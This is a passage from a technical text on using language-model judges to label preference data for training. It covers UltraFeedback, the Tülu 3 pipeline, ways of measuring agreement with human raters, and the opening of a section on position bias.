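$$-0.8 \log \sigma(r_D - r_A) - 0.2 \log \sigma(r_A - r_D),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(r_D - r_A) = 0.8$, or when D's reward is about 1.4 above A's. A hard label has no such stopping point, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Soft labels therefore let a judge's doubt limit how far apart the reward model places two similar responses. A developer who turns the label into an ordinary DPO pair loses this benefit.

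A developer can also combine probabilities with written reasoning in two steps. First, the developer replaces the unfinished line with a request to consider the coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality of each summary and explain which is better. Then the developer adds the judge's reasoning to the original prompt, restores the unfinished line and reads the probabilities. Judging each pair in both orders takes four calls. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning consistently brought the labels closer to human preferences, while the detailed guidelines and worked examples helped only on some tasks.

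### Several responses scored in one prompt

Comparing five responses in pairs takes ten comparisons, or twenty if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, instead gave GPT-4 all five responses at once. They were evaluating five versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each trained by a different method, on 160 questions. Their prompt adapts the wording of the two-response prompt. GPT-4 first compares the five answers and explains its judgement, then scores each one from 1 to 10. They told GPT-4 that answers may share a score, "but you should distinguish them as much as possible".

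GPT-4 sometimes used half points, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. For a question about whether job creation or technological progress matters more, it gave the five responses scores of 8.5, 8, 6, 5.5 and 4, which put all ten pairs in order. But for a question about how a medieval knight would introduce himself at a banquet, it gave scores of 8, 8, 7, 7 and 2, so two of the ten pairs were tied despite the instruction.

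Ranking answers by score can put models in a different order than averaging the scores does. Two of the five models averaged 6.45 and 6.05, but the lower-scoring one came out ahead when Hu and colleagues ranked the answers to each question and averaged the ranks. A lead of 0.1 is enough to move an answer up a whole rank, so many narrow wins can outweigh a few large losses. The same can happen with preference data, because a training pair doesn't record the size of the lead.

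The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance and level of detail as criteria, but not accuracy, which the two-response prompt includes. One question was how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute. The first model answered 200 million and attributed the figure to the International Telecommunication Union. The second cited an estimate of 70 billion a day, or about 49 million a minute. At least one of these figures must be badly wrong, and a judge with both answers in view could have noticed. In its published comments, GPT-4 praised the first answer for relying on a report and didn't mention the conflict. It scored the answers 9 and 7. The missing accuracy criterion may not be the reason, but the example shows that seeing two contradictory answers side by side doesn't ensure that a judge checks either.

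Another weakness of the template is that it labels the assistants with abbreviations of their training methods, such as "PPO" and "SFT". GPT-4's training data probably included claims that models trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, tend to beat models with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The prompt includes an instruction not to favour any name, but neutral labels such as A and B would have hidden the training methods.

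#### Baize and Nectar

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) used a similar prompt in *Baize* to produce training data. Their model wrote four responses to each question from a Quora dataset, and ChatGPT scored all four from 1 to 100 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The prompt specifies a first line containing only the four scores, separated by spaces, and an explanation on the next line. This format makes the scores easy for a program to read, but the explanation can't influence them because it comes afterward. A 100-point scale has more than enough values to distinguish four responses, although judges often use only round numbers.

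All four responses in Baize came from one model, though the prompt would work just as well with responses from several. Xu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring response and fine-tuned the model to imitate it. They discarded the other three, which could have served as rejected responses in training pairs.

A judge can also return a ranking without any scores. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built the Nectar dataset in 2023 by having GPT-4 rank seven responses to each prompt, most of them from different models. Each ranking orders 21 pairs without ties, but it doesn't show how close two neighbouring responses are in quality. If four of the seven were carpet answers A, B, C and D, the judge would have to rank one of A and B above the other, and the dataset would record this near-arbitrary choice in the same way as the decision to place D above C.

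### UltraFeedback: rating a response pool aspect by aspect

Each of the prompts above asks for a single overall judgement, so the judge has to decide how to weigh accuracy against detail or clarity. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) asked for several narrower ratings instead. They collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, obtained four responses to each (255,864 in total), and used GPT-4 as the judge.

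#### How the team chose the responses

For each instruction, the team drew four different models at random from a pool of 17. The pool included three commercial models (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Bard), ten models built on Llama or Llama 2, and four from other families. Their abilities varied widely, from GPT-4 down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. Each model answered about 24 per cent of the instructions, so GPT-4 judged one of its own responses in about a quarter of cases.

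A strong model's responses may share a recognisable style, and a reward model could learn to reward that style instead of quality. Cui and colleagues tried to prevent this by including several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These models write in a similar style but not equally well, so the same style appears in both good and bad responses. This only partly solves the problem, since the reward model may still pick up clues about which model wrote a response.

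To vary the responses further, the team gave each model a randomly chosen principle before it answered. One principle was to admit uncertainty with words such as "probably" or "I guess", and another was to end the answer with a confidence percentage. The researchers wrote a few principles by hand and used GPT-4 to write ten more based on each.

#### How GPT-4 scored them

GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 on four aspects. Instruction-following means meeting the goal and any restrictions in the instruction. Truthfulness means agreeing with the instruction and with known facts, without self-contradiction. An honest response expresses uncertainty where the model lacks knowledge, and a helpful one gives useful and correct information. The team used four techniques to make the ratings steadier:

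- *Decomposition.* The judge deals with one aspect at a time, which leaves less room for doubt about what a score covers.
- *Standard.* The prompt describes every score. For instruction-following, 1 means that the response is irrelevant, 3 that it complies in part, and 5 that it meets every requirement.
- *Reference.* All four responses appear in the same prompt, and the judge scores them together.
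- *Rationale.* The judge explains each score with reference to the descriptions.

Each instruction therefore needed four rating prompts, one per aspect, and produced sixteen ratings. Rating every response separately on every aspect would have taken sixteen prompts.

The following ratings of the carpet answers are invented. Answer E is new and gives confident, numbered instructions for scrubbing the wool with bleach.

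| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.50 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.50 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 |

The mean of four ratings from 1 to 5 can take 17 different values, so it separates responses better than a single rating on the same scale. Here it ranks B above A, but it also ranks E, whose advice would ruin the carpet, above C, which only refers the reader to a professional. In a simple average, high ratings for format and detail can make up for a falsehood. With separate ratings, but not with a single overall score, a developer could avoid this by giving truthfulness more weight or rejecting any response that scores below 3 on it.

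Cui and colleagues include an example of GPT-4's actual ratings, for a question about the best time to take vitamin D supplements. For instruction-following, GPT-4 gave a response from Falcon-40B-Instruct a 3, its own response a 4, and responses from Llama 2 70B Chat and UltraLM-13B a 5 each. It marked down the first two for lack of detail. The question had asked only for the general consensus, so the preference for detail seems to have affected a score that was supposed to measure something else, even though each aspect had its own heading.

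Cui and colleagues describe the rationales as reasoning that comes before the score, but in the example most of the ratings are printed above their rationales. If GPT-4 wrote them in that order, those rationales could not have improved their own ratings, though they might have influenced the ratings of later responses.

#### The critique and the faulty overall scores

GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each response, seeing one response at a time under a prompt that cast it as a teacher. It had to suggest specific improvements without giving the correct answer, then give the response an overall score from 1 to 10. UltraFeedback therefore contains two measures of general quality: the mean of four aspect ratings made with all the responses in view, and an overall score made with only one response in view. Developers could build training pairs from either.

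Argilla, a company that makes software for labelling data, reported in 2023 that some overall scores in the dataset were 10 when they should evidently have been 1. Its staff had sorted the responses by score, noticed that some at the very top looked poor, and found that the critiques of these responses were harsh. They could not have detected the error from the scores alone, since 10 is a valid score. The error is most harmful to methods that take the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, because it moves the worst response to the top. Argilla built its own version of the dataset using the mean of the aspect ratings instead of the overall score.

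### What the judge gains from seeing responses together

A judge that reads only carpet answer A may find nothing missing, but after also reading D, it can see that A omits a sensible precaution. The other responses give the judge an idea of what a good answer to this question could contain, which a general description of a score of 4 or 5 can't provide. Seeing A and D in a single prompt also helps the judge interpret the scale the same way for both.

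The drawback is that each score then depends on the other responses in the judge's prompt. C might get a 4 next to three weak answers and a 2 next to D. This makes the scores unsuitable for comparing responses to different questions. The problem matters much less for preference data, since both responses in a training pair answer the same question. But a developer who later adds a fifth model can't rate its responses alone and insert them into the existing ranking, as would be possible with separate ratings.

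UltraFeedback offers some evidence that the shared prompt helps. Cui and colleagues trained two reward models in the same way on the same mixture of UltraFeedback and three other datasets, except that one used the mean aspect ratings and the other used the overall scores. They tested how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response that human annotators preferred.

| Test set | Mean aspect ratings | Overall scores |
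|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.2% | 62.0% |
| OpenAI Summarization | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Stanford SHP | 73.7% | 73.6% |

Most of the difference comes from WebGPT, a set of answers to questions, where the gap is 3.2 points. WebGPT was also the only one of the four sets whose training data the team had left out of the mixture. On the other three, both reward models had learned from the same human preferences, which may have hidden any weakness in the GPT-4 scores. Cui and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap: the aspect ratings are more precise, and GPT-4 gave them with all four responses in view. The experiment changed both at once, so their effects can't be separated. The faulty scores may also have contributed, if they were still present when the team trained the second reward model.

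Not all later prompts encourage the judge to compare responses. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an aspect-by-aspect prompt that presents all the responses together but begins by describing them as independent and instructing the judge to evaluate them separately. This may be an attempt to make each response's score depend less on the others. But the judge still has the other responses in its context when it writes each rating, and it is unclear how much an instruction can reduce their influence.

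### The Tülu 3 pipeline

That prompt follows guidelines from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open project to turn Llama 3.1 base models into assistants, whose first author is Lambert. The Tülu 3 team updated the UltraFeedback method with newer models and used it on a larger scale:

1. The team selected prompts, including some that the model had already seen during fine-tuning and some that were new to it.
2. For each prompt, it drew four models at random from a pool. The pool had 22 outside models, from InternLM2.5 1.8B to GPT-4o. For some prompts, one response came from the Tülu model in training.
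3. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness.
4. The response with the highest mean became the chosen one, and the team picked the rejected response at random from those with a lower mean.

Under these rules, carpet answer D would be the chosen response, and A, B, C or E could be the rejected one. The final dataset contained 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

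The choice of judge made little difference. The team had five judges rate the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The models' average benchmark scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o Mini, a much cheaper judge, reached 56.9. Differences this small could easily change if the team repeated the training. The team said it chose GPT-4o for convenience, price and speed.

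More pairs from the same prompts didn't help either. UltraFeedback has four responses per instruction, which make up to six pairs. When the team used all the combinations, expanding the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000, average performance stayed about the same and scores on some benchmarks fell slightly. New prompts did improve the results. One advantage of scoring many responses at once is that it produces extra pairs with little extra work, but this matters less if those pairs barely improve the model, as seems to be the case here.

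#### A check on the judge's choices

The team could check some of GPT-4o's ratings directly. They had created more than 66,000 pairs from prompts with constraints that a program can verify, such as a limit on length, and had used GPT-4o's ratings to determine the chosen response in each pair. When they kept only the pairs whose chosen response passed the program's check, about 26,000 were left. In roughly three out of five pairs, then, the top-rated response had broken a constraint. Often all four responses may have broken it, so GPT-4o had no compliant response to pick. GPT-4o may also have missed violations, since language models are poor at counting words.

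Filtering out these pairs raised the score on IFEval, a test of such constraints, by only one point and slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks, and the team used the unfiltered version in its final data. A method that needed no judge worked better. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to loosen one constraint, and a response to the rewritten prompt served as the rejected response to the original, so the rejected response was worse by construction. Adding nearly 20,000 such pairs raised the IFEval score significantly, with little effect on the average.

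#### What a varied pool adds, and how it ages

Four samples from one model often share the same mistakes and omissions. If none of them mentions testing the detergent, comparing them cannot teach the model to mention it. Using responses from several models makes it more likely that at least one contains something the model in training would not have written. It also produces larger differences in quality, which are easier for a judge to recognise. In UltraFeedback, the GPT models had the highest average ratings on every aspect, and larger models generally scored above smaller ones.

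A pool is useful only while its best members are at least as good as the model being trained. The Tülu 3 team found that its own data beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the smaller model and 3.3 points for the larger one. According to the team, this is because most UltraFeedback responses came from models weaker than the 70-billion-parameter model being trained on them. The team also generated new responses and ratings for prompts from UltraFeedback and two other datasets, and models trained on the new versions did better than models trained on the originals. Both the responses and the judge had changed, but since swapping judges had made so little difference, the newer responses probably account for most of the improvement.

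Including some responses from the Tülu model being trained also gave better results than using outside models alone on the same prompts. This supports Lambert's view that preference data should contain such responses, although the evidence comes from a project he led. The final data contain 19,444 pairs that include a response from the Tülu model and 96,911 pairs from outside models on prompts reused from fine-tuning.

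Careful selection can matter more than the number of labelled pairs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports results for a curated mixture of 190,000 examples, fewer than in either Tülu 3 set. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on this mixture averaged 68.5 on the benchmarks of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, compared with 66.3 when trained on the Tülu 3 preference data. On the harder second version of the leaderboard, the averages were 42.8 and 40.7. A model based on Qwen 2.5 7B also scored between two and three points higher on each leaderboard with the smaller mixture.

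## How well model judgements agree with human ones

Researchers usually test a model judge by having people assess the same responses and calculating how closely the two sets of verdicts match. The same judge can look good or poor depending on which of several measures of agreement they use.

### Ways to measure agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the same response as a human annotator. Random guessing gives 50 per cent, or about 33 per cent if "tie" is a third option. This measure is the closest to preference data, since a training pair records only which response is better. But it treats all mistakes as equal. For a question about cleaning a carpet, ranking two good answers in the wrong order lowers the score as much as preferring an answer that recommends bleach.

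Measured agreement also depends on how researchers handle ties. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) had GPT-4o rate answers to questions in Southeast Asian languages on a scale of 1 to 10, then turned the ratings into comparisons, counting a gap of one point or less as a tie. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 64.9 per cent of the time with ties included and 91.3 per cent without them.

A lenient definition of agreement can hide the difference between a weak judge and a strong one. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Under a lenient count that accepts "incomplete" alongside "correct", Llama matched the human labels on 84.4 per cent of answers and Claude on 83.9 per cent. Under a strict count, Llama matched them on 54.2 per cent and Claude on 68.7 per cent.

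Raw agreement can also be high simply because one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters gave each verdict as often as they do now, but at random. For example, in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge with access to the official answers marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed with human raters 88.3 per cent of the time. The human raters marked 72.0 per cent of the answers correct, and the judge 62.1 per cent. Random verdicts in those proportions would agree 55.3 per cent of the time, so kappa is (0.883 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. A judge that marked every answer correct would have agreed with the human raters 72 per cent of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

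Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the responses are good, because a handful of disagreements can bring it close to zero even though the raters almost always agree. Researchers use different labels for similar kappa values. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) labels values from 0.2 to 0.4 fair, while *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) calls 0.344 moderate.

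For ratings, many studies report a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Kendall's tau uses only their order. It is 1 if two raters rank everything identically and −1 if one ranking reverses the other. Adding two points to every score from one rater changes neither measure.

The intraclass correlation (ICC), in the version that measures absolute agreement, does penalise such an offset. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

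$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The second term in the denominator is the variation from some raters scoring higher overall than others, and the third is all remaining variation. Suppose a person rates carpet answers A, B, C and D at 6, 6, 5 and 7, while the judge rates them 8, 8, 7 and 9. The correlation is 1, and both sets of ratings produce the same five training pairs. But the variance between answers is 0.67 and the variance between raters is 2, so the ICC is only 0.25. If the judge had scored each answer one point higher than the person instead of two, the ICC would be 0.57.

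The intraclass correlation (ICC) rises with the variety of the items as well as with agreement between raters, so it alone can't show whether a judge would produce good preference data. A judge that easily separates hate speech from polite conversation can have an excellent ICC and still be unable to choose between two decent answers to the same question.

### Why researchers compare judges with people

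People often disagree about which response is better, so a model's rate of agreement with people means little without knowing how often two people agree on the same pairs. The self-rewarding Llama model's 81.7 per cent agreement, for example, is hard to judge without that figure.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o checked 235 answers against a known correct answer and a known incorrect one. It agreed with one human rater 90.2 per cent of the time and with another 86.0 per cent of the time. The two raters agreed with each other more often, 95.7 per cent of the time. On open-ended questions, where people disagree more, 86 per cent agreement would be excellent.

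*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) measured agreement on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early assistant. The reference was the majority vote of three people. A fourth person agreed with it 62.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 agreed 60.5 per cent of the time. If only one side declared a tie, that counted as half an agreement. When the three people all voted differently, the researchers picked the reference at random, which lowered the best score anyone could reach.

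The same study had people and GPT-3.5 rate responses from 1 to 7. GPT-3.5's ratings differed from the average of three people's ratings by 0.9 points, and the fourth person's differed by 1.08. GPT-3.5 isn't necessarily the better rater, because it gave mostly 5s and 6s, while people often gave a 7, and a rater who avoids the extremes is seldom far from an average. Human judgements also depended on whether people rated responses or compared them. When Bansal and colleagues converted human ratings into comparisons, the result differed from a direct human comparison of the same two responses in 58 per cent of cases. Ties probably account for some of this, since two responses can easily get the same score on a seven-point scale.

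The best-known early figures come from Zheng and colleagues, who wrote the comparison prompt described in the previous section. For MT-Bench, six models answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, voted on answers to their own questions.

| Who agreed with a person | Data | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
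| GPT-4, comparisons | MT-Bench, first question | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4, ratings | MT-Bench, first question | 60% | 85% |
| Another person | MT-Bench, first question | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4, comparisons | Chatbot Arena | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5, comparisons | Chatbot Arena | 54% | 83% |
| Claude v1, comparisons | Chatbot Arena | 53% | 84% |

Researchers usually cite Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with people 85 per cent of the time, more often than two people agreed with each other. That figure covers only the 859 of 1,343 votes in which both GPT-4 and the person picked a winner. Excluding ties also makes GPT-3.5 look nearly as good as GPT-4, with 83 per cent agreement. GPT-3.5 often changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, and Zheng and colleagues counted those cases as ties, so its figure leaves out almost half of the votes.

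Agreement between GPT-4 and people also rose with the difference in ability between the models being compared, from about 70 per cent for closely matched models to nearly 100 per cent for very unequal ones. This supports the earlier point that a varied pool of responses is easier for a judge to label.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if its judgement is no better than theirs. Suppose each person has an 80 per cent chance of picking the more popular response. Two people then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time, but a judge that always picked the more popular response would agree with a random person 80 per cent of the time. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a similar gap for research reports written by AI systems. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58 per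 cent of the time. But with only ten pairs of reports, the confidence interval for the judge ran from 54 to 80 per cent, so the difference may be due to chance.

### A study of three grading scales

In the GPT-5-mini experiment described earlier, the judge's ratings changed with the scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested which scale brings judges' ratings closest to people's. They took 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Twelve graduate students scored every item on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students waited about a week or more before scoring the same benchmark on a different scale, so that they would be less likely to remember their earlier scores.

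The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B. People and models could both give fractional scores, so the scales differed in range but not in granularity.

Li and colleagues averaged the twelve human scores for each item, averaged the six judges' scores, and calculated the ICC between the two averages. They also calculated each panel's reliability, an ICC that shows how consistent its average score would be if the panel were replaced with other raters of the same kind.

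| Scale | Reliability of human panel | Reliability of judge panel | ICC between people and judges | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale, which many rating prompts use. The judges as a panel were nevertheless slightly more reliable on the 0–10 scale than on the other two. Much of the drop in agreement came from the male raters, whose ICC with the judges fell from 0.839 on the 0–5 scale to 0.751 on the 0–10 scale, while the women's fell only from 0.831 to 0.805. The men also agreed less with one another on the 0–10 scale. Since there were only six men, the result may partly reflect the habits of one or two people.

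The pooled figures conceal large differences between tasks. In the next table, the last two columns give the panels' reliability on the 0–5 scale.

| Benchmark | ICC, 0–5 | ICC, 0–10 | ICC, 0–100 | Judge panel | Human panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B, similarity of sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 0.969 | 0.978 |
| ToxiGen, toxic language | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| MoralChoice, moral decisions | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 0.957 | 0.949 |
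| SummEval, summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 0.573 | 0.930 |
| TruthfulQA, true and false answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 0.820 | 0.881 |
| MT-Bench, general questions | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 0.632 | 0.899 |

MT-Bench and SummEval most resemble the material in preference data, and model and human ratings agreed only weakly on both, whichever scale was used. Agreement on MT-Bench was highest with the 0 to 10 scale, so the study gives no clear reason to abandon ten-point ratings of chatbot answers.

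The judges also disagreed with each other on MT-Bench, with a panel reliability of 0.632 compared with 0.899 for people. The human panel was twice as large, and larger panels are more reliable, but adjusting for this with the standard formula still gives about 0.82 for a panel of six people.

The average gap between human and judge scores on MT-Bench was still small, about 8 per cent of the 0–10 scale. Most of the answers probably deserved similar scores, so even small errors could hide the differences between them. The same problem arises when a judge rates several good answers to one prompt.

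The choice of judge model affected agreement with humans more than the choice of scale did. On the 0–5 scale, the intraclass correlation (ICC) with the human average ranged from 0.596 for Mistral 7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues also tested Llama and Gemini at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. The 0–5 scale was best or joint best in six of the eight combinations of model and temperature. But Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale varied from 0.704 to 0.784 across temperatures, a wider range than the difference between scales in the pooled results.

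Graduate students are not typical annotators, and 25 items per benchmark is a small sample for ranking three scales. All six judges ran without extended reasoning, which developers can now switch on in many models. The study also measured agreement on scores across varied items, which is a different test from whether a judge correctly ranks several responses to one prompt.

### Judging expert work

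In medicine and law, qualified annotators are expensive and often disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that reported how often a model judge agreed with experts. Agreement ranged from 66 to 96 per cent, with a median of 83. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but with the majority of experts only 51 per cent.

Agreement between models and humans is lower for diagnosis and safety. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.47 to 0.71 on such tasks, where 1 is perfect. Physicians scored only 0.57 to 0.73 against each other, so the low agreement is partly because these cases have no agreed answer.

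Other medical studies found errors that mostly went in one direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), judges and clinicians assessed whether 50 responses showed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. The paper points out that adding judges doesn't solve the problem, because all four can agree and still be wrong. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), judges generally agreed with specialists on the best AI model but not on the order of the rest, and they reported larger differences between models. GPT-5.5's ranking had an average Kendall's tau of −0.2 with the specialists' rankings, partly because GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers.

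Agreement can also vary between criteria. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends testing a judge on each criterion separately. The same advice applies to datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose judge rated four aspects of every response, because good agreement on instruction-following would not show that the honesty ratings are sound.

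Studies of legal tasks have found mixed levels of agreement. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation*, three legal experts assessed how satisfied the parties in 50 simulated disputes would be. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.344, and three judge models had kappas between 0.229 and 0.358 with the experts' majority vote. On the risk of litigation, a more concrete question, the experts' kappa was 0.613, and the models reached similar levels. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a model's grading of answers to a Polish legal qualification exam differed substantially from the human examiners' grading.

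An average score can hide a serious disagreement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5, close to the examiners' average of 5.3. The essay reached an acceptable conclusion but didn't cite the section of the law that decided the case, so the strictest examiner gave it minimal credit. All three models noticed the omission but treated it as a modest flaw. They understood the essay much as that examiner did but applied a different standard, and averaging the human scores can't establish which standard is right.

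### Questions the judge cannot answer

A model judge may prefer a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, or because the answer misleads it on a question it could have solved. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both orders. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases, including on an elementary problem that it solved when asked separately. When told to solve each problem itself first, it still failed in 6 cases, often by copying a mistake from the answers it was judging. Giving it a reference solution that it had produced in a separate conversation reduced the failures to 3.

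*JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on difficult pairs in which one response is objectively correct. Even after writing its own reference answer, GPT-4o picked the correct response only 56.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models can solve much harder problems and should do better on the same pairs. But the models that write the responses have also improved, so new preference data will include harder questions.

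*No Free Labels* tested this dependence with finance questions and 1,200 responses that people had labelled. According to a summary in *Enterprise AI Analysis*, judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and they agreed with human annotators much more when given reference answers written by people. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites work that found judges without a reference tend to score wrong answers too highly. It also warns that judges given only a reference may mark down correct answers that the reference omits.

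References also make judges more consistent with each other. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), average agreement between eleven open judge models rose from 76.6 to 81.4 per cent when they had a reference answer. Most of the benefit came from the first reference, as the judges' average accuracy was 81.4 per cent with one and 82.3 per cent with five.

### Does better agreement train a better model?

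Developers who want preference data care about agreement only if it leads to a better model. Lee and colleagues measured both agreement and model quality. They first tested how often PaLM 2 Large, given different prompts, preferred the same response as a human annotator.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short instructions, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
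| Short instructions, written reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instructions, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed instructions, eight examples | 69.8% | – | – |
| Detailed instructions, written reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The best prompt raised agreement with human judgements by less than three percentage points over the simplest prompt on every task. The size of the judge model had a much larger effect. On summaries, agreement was 78.0 per cent for PaLM 2 Large, 73.8 for the small version and 62.7 for the extra-small one.

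Lee and colleagues compare the judge's 78.0 per cent with an earlier estimate that human annotators agreed on 73 to 77 per cent of pairs in the same dataset. The comparison probably favours the judge, because they tested it only on pairs for which the annotators were highly confident, and those should be easier than average.

They then trained some models on human labels and others on AI labels, and had people compare the responses. Summaries from the model trained on human labels beat those of the fine-tuned baseline 73 per cent of the time, and summaries from the model trained on AI labels did so 71 per cent of the time. In a direct comparison, people preferred each model's summaries half the time. For helpful dialogue, the model trained on human labels beat the baseline 64 per cent of the time and the one trained on AI labels 63 per cent. People preferred the model trained on AI labels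 in 52 per cent of direct comparisons, which was not significantly different from half.

Training on AI labels produced a more harmless model than training on human labels. Human evaluators rated 88 per cent of its responses harmless, compared with 76 per cent for the model trained on human labels and 64 per cent for the baseline. The AI judge had disagreed with human annotators on more than a quarter of the harmlessness pairs, which should have made the model worse if the human labels had been ideal.

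Labels from a judge with much lower agreement also produced a good model. In the same-size experiment described earlier, the summariser trained on labels from the extra-small PaLM 2 did not have a significantly lower win rate against the baseline than the one trained on the large judge's labels. In another experiment, however, Lee and colleagues trained two models that differed only in how well their AI labels matched human ones, and the model with the better-matched labels won significantly more often. Agreement therefore matters, but it is a poor guide to how much a model will improve.

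An agreement figure doesn't separate random errors from bias, and only the random errors average out over many labels. If a judge disagrees with people on 20 per cent of pairs because it favours longer responses, a model trained on its labels will learn to write longer responses. The same number of random errors would do much less harm.

### Can model labels replace human ones?

For everyday tasks such as summarising a Reddit post, these results support using model labels. A strong judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, its labels cost far less, and people like the models trained on them as much as those trained on human labels. Human labels are also imperfect. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the evaluators' biases and inconsistencies. Combining human and AI labels may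 not help much. When Lee and colleagues did so, the resulting model was no better than one trained on human labels alone, though they tried only a few ways of combining them.

The evidence from RLAIF is narrow because it comes from one family of 2023 models and from tasks that ordinary raters can assess. Those raters may also miss errors that a specialist would catch. If the human evaluators and the model judge both rate a fluent but false answer highly, the agreement figures and the scores in the final preference tests will be high despite the error.

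The problem grows as the models being judged become more capable than the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* studies the practice of evaluating a new model with many verdicts from a judge model, then correcting them with a small number of trusted labels. It proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The proof is about evaluating models, not training them, but a developer checking a judge's labels on difficult prompts has a similar problem.

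Lee and colleagues warn that training on AI labels can pass on and amplify the judge's biases. They recommend treating the preferences of trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

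## Position bias in comparisons

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. For example, if a judge comparing carpet answers A and D chooses A when A comes first and D when D comes first, its choice depends on their order.

### Three measures

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, use three measures to separate position bias from ordinary randomness:

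- *Repetition stability* is how often the judge gives the same verdict when it receives exactly the same prompt again.
- *Position consistency* is how often it picks the same response after the two responses swap places.
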